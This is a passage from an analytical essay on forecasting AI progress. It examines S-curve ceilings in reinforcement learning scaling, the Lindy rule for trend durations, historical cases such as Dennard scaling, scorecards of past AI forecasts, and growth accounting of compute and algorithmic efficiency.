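The loss is an average over all tokens, but only a few of them may determine whether an answer is good. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a proof is correct, and the model's probability of choosing it rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln(9), or 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022, which would be too small to see on a plot.

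Small gains in accuracy per step can also add up to large gains on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% that rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The length of task grows a hundredfold even though accuracy has almost stopped rising. Even Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and others, who make this point.

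The argument assumes that errors are independent, that the system never corrects one, and that the error rate keeps falling towards zero. If the error rate levels off at 0.5% per step, task length levels off at about 138 steps. So a ceiling on accuracy limits usefulness when it is noticeably below 100%, as some ceilings in reinforcement learning are.

### A ceiling predicted and then observed

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that turned language models into reasoning models. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) of experiments to find out how performance depends on the computing power used at this stage.

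Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the share of correct answers. To these pass rates they fitted

R = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computing power used so far, R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of computing power in place of the date.

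Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to data from the largest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. They then trained the model to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. Its ceiling was 100%, or 74% when they left out the first 5,000 hours, while the S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases. Three repetitions of a smaller run produced ceilings within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, and the researchers take two points as the margin of error.

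This is the best evidence so far that a saturating curve can predict an AI system's performance, but the fit was made late in the curve. By the published parameters, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 took it to 98%. The curve was therefore predicting a further rise in performance of at most about three percentage points. In the shorter runs, which were fitted to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000, the standard recipe had made about 90% of its eventual gain when the extrapolation began. Modis's rule of thumb is to have data from at least half the curve, so it is unsurprising that these fits worked.

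Later work shows that predicting a plateau is much harder when the data stop earlier. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the first 200 steps of each run with an S-curve and with a straight line in the logarithm of computing power, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, with an average R-squared above 0.99. They then extended both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems bent as the S-curve predicted. Nothing in the first 200 steps had shown which run was about to level off.

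Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, met the same difficulty with small models trained to solve chess puzzles. They concluded that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach saturation, and used the straight line for their main analysis. Of the four model sizes they trained with reinforcement learning, only the smallest had enough data to determine an S-curve. Reports of steady gains deserve the same caution as reports of a ceiling. Meta announced that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps, but the middle of an S-curve also looks straight on that scale.

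### What the ceiling belongs to

Khatri and colleagues' ceiling of about 65% isn't a limit on the mathematical ability of AI, or even on reinforcement learning. It moved whenever they made certain changes to the training:

| Training run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,300 |
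| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,900 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,200 |

In an earlier version of the recipe, just calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The 52% ceiling was therefore due to rounding error, not a limit of the method.

Improvements like this one, which need little extra computing power, may run out, however. When Khatri and colleagues removed the components of their finished recipe one at a time, nearly all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, although training became less efficient. A larger model, longer answers or larger batches still raised the ceiling. With either of the last two, the model needed more than four times as much computing power to get halfway to its ceiling.

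The ceiling also depends on the test. Some runs with small batches stopped improving early on other benchmarks while still improving on the held-back problems. A forecaster could have fitted a plateau to one set of scores and continued growth to the other, although both came from the same model. The shape of the trend also depends on the scoring scale. In reinforcement learning outside language models, average reward often rises unevenly. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, instead rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, and that its fits extrapolate reliably across up to a hundredfold increase in computing power.

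Pretraining also shifts the ceiling. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. For the smallest models in this comparison, pretraining loss also predicted the fitted ceiling. Similarly, a language model trained on mathematical text improved faster during reinforcement learning, and did better afterward, the longer it had been pretrained.

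The ceiling still matters, because developers would hit it soon if they did nothing except train for longer. With a steepness of 1.7, a recipe goes from 2% to 98% of its eventual gain as computing power grows a hundredfold. Khatri and colleagues note that the computing power for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3. Two increases of that size could take an unchanged recipe on an unchanged base model through almost its entire curve. Forecasts of continued growth therefore depend on developers changing the recipe.

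### When one method replaces another

Aviation has been through several changes of method. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that, as he understands it, three or four generations of engine produced the airspeed record, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation, which he identifies as ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h. The record has stood since because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor.

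Forecasting aircraft performance required knowing the limit of the current engine and judging whether anyone would pay for the next one. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft might have found the limit of propellers correctly and still been badly wrong about the future of flight, because jets replaced them. After that, a forecast that assumed another engine would always come along would eventually have been wrong too. For AI, the experiments on reinforcement learning provide only the limit of the current method, and they don't show whether anyone will pay to develop another.

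#### The product of several S-curves

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about what successive methods do to the total. They assume that the methods multiply each other's effects, that each follows an S-curve with the same growth rate, and that the inflection points are evenly spaced. With k methods and a gap of α between inflection points, total capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))

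Before the first inflection point, all k curves grow exponentially, so the total grows as exp(kx). When a method passes its inflection point, it soon stops contributing, and the growth rate falls by about 1. The total keeps growing until the last method passes its inflection point, and then levels off.

Take three methods with inflection points in years 4, 8 and 12:

| Year | Level as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time | Growth over the next two years |
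| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 in 100 billion | 2.8 months | 361-fold |
| 4 | 3 in a million | 3.4 months | 86-fold |
| 6 | 0.03% | 4.2 months | 34-fold |
| 8 | 0.9% | 5.5 months | 12-fold |
| 10 | 10% | 8.3 months | 4.7-fold |
| 12 | 49% | 16 months | 1.8-fold |
| 14 | 88% | 68 months | 1.1-fold |

Although the oldest method is levelling off in year 6, the total would still grow nearly 4,000-fold. Its growth rate would fall every year, however, so a forecast that assumed a constant doubling time from year 6 onward would soon be much too high.

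The steady slowing comes from an unrealistic assumption. In the formula, the method whose inflection point is in year 12 already grows at its full rate in year 0, before anyone has invented it. This is like assuming that jet engines were making aircraft faster in 1910. The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data avoids this problem. It multiplies the base model's ability by 1 plus a term for reasoning, and that factor stays close to 1 until reasoning begins to matter.

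Giving every method a factor of this kind changes the result. Suppose each one eventually multiplies capability by 100, so its factor is 1 + 99 × σ(x - iα) for method number i, and the inflection points are ln(100), or about 4.6, years apart. This factor equals

(1 + exp(x - (i - 1)α)) / (1 + exp(x - iα))

so each numerator cancels the denominator of the method before. The product of three methods is

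(1 + exp(x)) / (1 + exp(x - 3α))

From year 3 to year 11, the growth rate stays within 6% of its full value, and capability doubles about every eight months. The three successive S-curves, each a hundredfold increase, combine into one larger S-curve, and capability then levels off at a million times its starting value.

If only two methods existed, the ceiling would be 10,000, but the growth rates in the two cases would differ by just 4% in year 6. A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from a series of methods that each run out quickly, and it provides almost no information about whether another method will follow. The smoothness in this example depends on convenient spacing between methods. Longer gaps would leave flat stretches, and shorter ones would produce bursts of faster growth.

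### Was reasoning a one-off?

Ge and colleagues' forecast of a plateau holds only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. They point out that new technologies often improve very fast at first, and that developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year when the paper appeared. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, and say that judging whether to expect another requires knowledge of the field, not curve fitting.

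The rival view is that reasoning was the latest in a regular supply of methods. Alexander points out that researchers keep inventing ways to generate data when existing data run short, though he also asks how long they can continue. Ge and colleagues' list of limitations gives this view some support, because reasoning looks less exceptional when past progress is divided more finely. They write that much of the progress before GPT-4 came from larger models, more data and basic instruction tuning (training models to follow requests), and that both parts of their model could be divided further, into data engineering, training algorithms and network architecture.

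Counting breakthroughs can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on what counts as one. The METR data that Ge and colleagues used cover nearly seven years. If breakthroughs arrive at random and reasoning was the only one in that time, there is about a 25% chance of another within two years. Someone who divides the same progress into five breakthroughs gets 76%. Even with an agreed definition, a single event is too little data to estimate how often breakthroughs happen. With one in seven years, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one every 280 years to one every 15 months.

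#### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. If it only makes a model more likely to use approaches it already had, the ceiling of reinforcement learning depends on the base model, and a slowdown in pretraining would eventually slow progress in reasoning too.

The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after it was trained on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training narrowed the range of strategies the model used. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may not have been new, since a strategy the original model rarely used could easily be absent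 from 16 answers.

A better test gives both models many attempts. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training. However, the most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model was right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues help explain why the results differ. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

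### Evidence that would decide it

The most direct evidence would come from testing methods now in development. Researchers could apply a new method and the current one to the same base model, train until each is well past the midpoint of its S-curve, and test both on the same held-back problems. If successive methods keep raising the ceiling by similar amounts, the supply of such methods hasn't run out. If the best candidates only reach the old ceiling sooner, reasoning starts to look like a one-time advance.

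Such comparisons can mislead if made too early, because a better method can look worse at first. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger batch size led to the higher ceiling. But according to their fitted curves, the run with larger batches had made only 15% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 70% for the run with the standard batch size. Outsiders also have less information to work with. Ge and colleagues say they don't know enough about leading models to break down progress in more detail.

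It would also help to know how widely each method's gains spread. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics shifted the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks, and that adding coding problems improved coding but not everything else. If reasoning has to be trained separately for each field, its rise is made up of many smaller S-curves that start at different times. A plateau in mathematics would then be weak evidence about fields where such training has hardly begun, but developers would have to pay for training in each field in turn.

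Finally, forecasters could measure how much research effort each gain requires, counting both people and the computing power for experiments. If every doubling of the time horizon takes 20% more effort than the last, the pace still stays constant as long as effort per month also grows by 20% with each doubling. If effort per month stopped growing, a doubling that took four months would be followed by doublings that took 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 and 8.3 months. The time horizon would then grow as a power law in time, with an exponent of about 3.8, so new methods that become steadily harder to find would produce a lasting slowdown but no ceiling.

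## What can be said about a trend's end without knowing its cause?

A forecaster who can't measure research effort and doesn't trust a fitted ceiling can still use the Lindy rule to estimate the probability that a trend will end, based on how long it has lasted.

The argument behind the rule comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993). Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott thought of it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the date of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would stand for another one third to three times its current age, or between 2 years 8 months and 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

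The same reasoning works for any span of time. Suppose an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend and finds that it has lasted T years. The trend will end within a further t years only if at least T/(T + t) of its life is already over. For a random arrival, the chance of that is

1 - T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019 and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years, which matches the formula's 2/9 for T = 7 and t = 2. He also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, not the mean. The chance of lasting at least t more years is 7/(7 + t), which shrinks so slowly that the mean is infinite. If the remaining life were capped at 100 years, the mean would be 19 years, and with a cap of 1,000 years it would be 35. The mean therefore depends mostly on a limit that the rule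 doesn't supply.

Some versions of the rule use the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technologies might remain detectable, defines the law as future life expectancy being proportional to present age. In one distribution with a mean of seven years, the chance of lasting another t years is (7/(7 + t))². Its median is only 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

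### What counts as the trend

The choice of starting date matters even more. Besides 2019, the trend could start at either of Epoch AI's dates for the recent speed-up, or in 2010, when computing power for training began to grow much faster than before. By late 2026 the rule gives:

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 (fast growth in training compute) | 16.5 years | 11% |
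| 2019 (Alexander's date) | 7.5 years | 21% |
| April 2024 (Epoch AI's change of pace) | 2.6 years | 43% |
| September 2024 (first reasoning models) | 2.2 years | 48% |

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a past trend broke. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family as atypical. If they are included, the best fit has a slowdown in 2018. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the 2024 speed-up in capabilities may be a measurement artefact. If so, the trend didn't break in 2024, and the younger ages in the table are wrong.

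There is a way to use the whole record without choosing between 2019 and 2024. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown chance of breaking per year, λ. It then lasts T years with probability exp(-λT). Someone who considers every value of λ equally likely beforehand, and has seen T years without a break, should expect t more years without one with probability

∫ exp(-λ(T + t)) dλ / ∫ exp(-λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

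which is the Lindy rule again. If the record of T years includes one break, the same calculation gives (T/(T + t))². For one break in 7.5 years, the chance of another within two years is 38%, or about 21% a year.

These figures are the chance that the trend changes in either direction, not just that it slows down. The change in 2024 was a speed-up. If later changes are equally likely to be speed-ups or slowdowns, only half of the 38%, about 19%, is the chance that the trend's next change is a slowdown.

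Gott (2007) also accepts an exception that may apply to AI. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, he explains that he wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see its beginning. Many people began following AI trends because progress had just become dramatic. They didn't arrive at a random moment, so for them the rule exaggerates the chance of an early end.

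### When age is a poor guide

Caves accepts the argument only for an observer who doesn't know the trend's age. Half of all people are in the first half of their lives, but a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday doesn't have a 50% chance of living to 100. Once the age is known, the correct formula in Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, is

chance of lasting t more years = S(T + t) / S(T)

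where S(T) is the share of such things that last at least T years. This equals the Lindy rule only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T. That assumption is reasonable for something with no recognisable time scale, and absurd for people, who have a typical lifespan.

For some processes, age has no bearing on how much longer they will last. Caves imagines an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes that has already survived for 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of surviving another hour, but the true figure is 5%, the same as for an atom excited a second ago.

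In 1999 Caves also listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, which made the six bets worth a total of $3,000 to Gott on average. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

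Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Of 44 New York shows running on the day his paper came out, 40 had closed by 2007, all within his 95% range. Among 313 world leaders in power that day, the range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still undecided. But both groups were chosen without regard to age, and Caves agrees that the rule works for such groups. These results don't support applying it to one trend of known age.

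Gott grants that better information narrows the range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed that range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord defends the rule on the grounds that many different mechanisms produce Lindy-like lifetimes, so it is useful when there is little else to go on. That is a sensible defence of the rule as a starting point, but we do know some things about AI. For example, spending on computing power can't keep outgrowing the economy for many years, and Caves says that this kind of time scale should replace the rule.

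### Early calls and a real break

Forecasters have often announced turning points that didn't come. Alexander's best example is solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency predicted in its World Energy Outlook that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. Solar prices show how long such a trend can run. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. After adjusting for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. Since 1980, it had dropped by about 10% a year.

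The United Nations made the corresponding mistake about falling birth rates, although South Korea's rate did eventually rise, from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024. A forecaster who had predicted a rise every year would have been right in 2024, after many years of being wrong.

Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Its cost rose by a factor of two or three while solar became cheaper. A list of only such mistakes could make optimism about technology look as foolish as Alexander's examples make predictions of an early plateau look.

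#### Dennard scaling

The end of Dennard scaling in computer chips is a break with a well-understood physical cause. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If all lengths shrink by a factor k, then C and V also fall by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power falls by k², and so does its area. The chip therefore runs faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

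This worked for about thirty years, until engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor switches on) drops by roughly a tenth of a volt. That relationship depends on the transistor's temperature, not on its size. With V fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k while raising its frequency by k leaves its power unchanged but packs that power into an area k² times smaller, so halving all lengths quadruples the heat per unit area.

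Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 in 2004, then took about 20 years to reach 6.2. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Because growth in clock speed slowed sharply and growth in transistor counts did not, a forecast that "computers will stop improving" would have been too vague to score.

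In 2004 the Lindy rule would have given a thirty-year-old trend only a 6% chance of ending within two years. The trend's end in that time doesn't refute the rule, since unlikely things happen. But an engineer measuring leakage current knew far more than the rule could provide and, as with airspeed, could see the limit because the mechanism was known.

### How often do technology trends break?

Famous cases like these can't show how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond used a fairer sample of cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, chosen mainly because the data were available. At each date in each record, they extended the recent rate of change, using only the data up to that point, and compared the result with what happened. Basing each forecast on five yearly changes gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

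In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the squared yearly volatility, is

(m - 1)/(m - 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulating shocks, and τ²/m from not knowing the true slope. For transistors, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24. A two-year forecast based on five changes would therefore typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, while the expected improvement is a factor of 2.7.

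A version of the model that lets successive shocks be correlated matched the observed errors well. Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends do break, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless. This is evidence against expecting a trend to break just because it has lasted a long time.

However, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their improvement over the whole record wasn't statistically significant. A forecaster working in the past couldn't have known which ones these would be, so leaving them out probably makes trends look more durable than they are.

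The results also don't transfer easily to AI. Faster-improving technologies had more volatile trends, and the fastest in the set was DNA sequencing, where the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year. If a time horizon doubles every four months, its natural logarithm rises by 2.1 a year. Costs and task lengths are different kinds of measure, but applying these error rates to time horizons means going well outside the range where anyone has checked them.

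Other researchers have counted upward jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more progress at once than another century of the old trend would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers picked trends they thought might contain such jumps, so their count is at best a loose upper bound on the frequency. *A prior for technological discontinuities* had the same problem. A commenter compared its rate of 32% with 42% in a set of cases his own team had investigated, then pointed out that the cases were broad categories such as robotics, and that the rate for single technologies could be much lower.

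A comparable count of slowdowns is hard to find. To be useful, it would have to cover trends chosen before anyone looked at how they ended, and use the same definition of a break for all of them.

### AI's own record

Critics have announced an AI plateau before. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose afterward, from 119 for GPT-3.5, from the same month, to 126 for GPT-4, released a year later. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the index is weak evidence for the size of the gain. Marcus was also writing largely about reliability and reasoning, which a combined benchmark score captures only in part.

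In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading developers were getting smaller gains from building larger models. The best index score at the time was 136. OpenAI's o1 reached 142 in December. OpenAI also demonstrated o3 that month, and Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that its results were well beyond what people had anticipated, though he found its release underwhelming by comparison. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. The best score had risen by about 18 points in a year, more than twice the pace before 2024.

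The reports had a point about pretraining. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137, below o1. But the reports were wrong to infer a plateau in AI from weaker returns to pretraining, because the first reasoning models were already on sale. After o3-mini came out in January 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* similarly described progress since GPT-4 as slow and incremental. Within ten months the best score was 13 points above o3-mini's.

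Forecasters who expected no plateau also misjudged the pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* says that time horizons of eight hours by August 2025 had seemed plausible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. It lowers its estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicts doublings of about 170 days for the next two years. From GPT-5's 3.5 hours on METR's newer tasks, that implies about 7.5 hours in February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or a little over 7 without the public tasks. The forecast looks somewhat slow so far, but the two years aren't over.

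#### Scoring the forecasters

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with what happened over 18 months. He includes his own, some of which he made on LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions. Some of the results are:

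| Question | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

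Todd had been more optimistic than most on both benchmarks. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The progress they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

Todd's largest miss was in mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, and Todd expects that validation could take years.

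The timing of the comparison exaggerates the pattern, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

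The misses are also closely related. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue or fall back to the old one, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and that one wrong guess made several forecasts too low. His table of results is good evidence that forecasters put too much weight on an early slowdown in 2025 and 2026, but it is closer to one observation than to a dozen when judging whether they would make the same mistake about 2028.

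### A forecast with no date for the slowdown

Todd's halfway numbers were an attempt to allow for a slowdown without knowing when it would come. A better way is to assign probabilities to possible dates. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* did this in 2022 for the computing power used in training, which had been doubling every six months. It assumed that growth would fall back towards its older pace, with doublings about every 20 months, after roughly 8, 12 or 18 years. It weighted these scenarios 75%, 20% and 5%, and simulated 10,000 paths.

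Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 operations, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26. It presented this as an extrapolation of past trends, not its best guess. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. The projection allowed for uncertainty in the date of the trend's break, but that couldn't account for an error in its other assumptions.

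The same approach works for time horizons. Start from 16 hours with doublings every four months, and give every year the same chance of a break, after which horizons double every seven months. The last column replaces the slowdown with a complete stop and gives the chance that horizons are still below one working month, 167 hours, after two years:

| Yearly chance of a break | Chance of no break in two years | Median horizon after two years | Horizon exceeded with 90% probability | Chance of staying below 167 hours if the break is a stop |
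| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 1,024 hours | 420 hours | 11% |
| 20% | 64% | 1,024 hours | 262 hours | 22% |
| 40% | 36% | 577 hours | 207 hours | 44% |

The 20% row is close to the estimate from one break in 7.5 years, if every break is a slowdown. If half of all breaks are speed-ups, the 10% row better estimates the risk of a slowdown, and the forecast should also include a matching range above 1,024 hours.

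A halfway forecast would give 420 hours, but in the 20% row the chance of ending up below that is only 20%, and the most likely single outcome is 1,024 hours. The table also leaves out errors in the starting point. METR's interval for a single model can span a factor of six, so the measured values would scatter more widely than the table shows.

If the trend has a 20% chance of breaking each year, four-month doublings have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. A ten-year forecast therefore depends much less on whether the trend breaks than on how early it breaks and how fast growth is afterwards.

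## Which limits on inputs would justify a date?

An engineer who measured leakage current could have dated the end of Dennard scaling because she knew which physical limit was approaching and how fast. To date a slowdown in AI in the same way, a forecaster needs:

- an input that drives progress, with evidence that progress slows when the input does
- a measured limit on the supply of that input
- the date when demand will reach the limit at its present growth
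- a reason why developers can't get the same progress from something else

A slowdown in one input is not enough to justify a date for a slowdown in capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, which is about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. A forecast based on this input alone would have predicted that AI capabilities would slow in 2024, but growth in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons sped up that year. The leading developers were getting a growing share of the world's chips and had found a new use for them in reasoning training.

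### A growth account

Economists split growth into the contributions of its inputs, and the same method works here. Let C be the computing power used to train the best models, often just called compute, and let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given result. Their product is called effective compute. Its logarithmic growth rate is a sum:

g = ln(yearly growth factor of C) + ln(yearly growth factor of A)

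If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold and g is 2.71. If compute growth then falls to 2-fold, effective compute grows only 6-fold and g falls by about a third, to 1.79. If the time horizon's growth rate falls in proportion, its doubling time rises from four months to six.

Both starting figures are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the growth of training compute at 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the growth of efficiency at 3-fold, with a 90% interval from 2 to 6. Whitfill and colleagues infer 3.5-fold from time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The table shows what the same fall in compute growth does under different assumptions about efficiency:

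| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Fall in g | Doubling time, starting from 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37-fold a year | 18% | 4.9 months |
| 6-fold a year | 27% | 5.5 months |
| 3-fold a year | 34% | 6.0 months |
| 2-fold a year | 40% | 6.6 months |
| Depends on compute and on research staff | 50% | 8.0 months |
| 3-fold at first, depends on compute alone | 57% | 9.3 months |

The last two rows allow for the fact that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

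dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much research output rises with E, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in compute therefore slows algorithmic progress too, after a delay of some months by the paper's estimate.

The weights in the row with research staff come from estimates for OpenAI that the paper cites. In these estimates, staff have about two thirds of the weight in research and compute has about one third, and staff grow 1.6-fold a year. By the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth would then slow horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when research depends on compute alone.

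Progress doesn't stop in any of these cases. But they all assume that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. When Whitfill and colleagues instead assumed diminishing returns, for which their data provide weak evidence, the slowdown in OpenAI's spending plans delayed one-week horizons by seven years instead of two.

Better algorithms could also make up for scarce compute. If compute grew 2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will offset part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Whether automated researchers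 would still have to wait for compute-heavy experiments is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is labelled a rough research note, treats this objection as serious but ultimately unconvincing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research has to wait for compute, so their model can't settle the dispute.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

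Growth in effective compute accounts for the old trend in time horizons much better than the recent one. In the Llama and Qwen models that Whitfill and colleagues tested, ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year and double every 6.8 months. Doubling every four months, as in the recent trend, would require effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. The agreement with METR's older seven-month trend may be partly luck, since the 2.8 comes from only two families of models, but the shortfall for the recent trend is too large to ignore.

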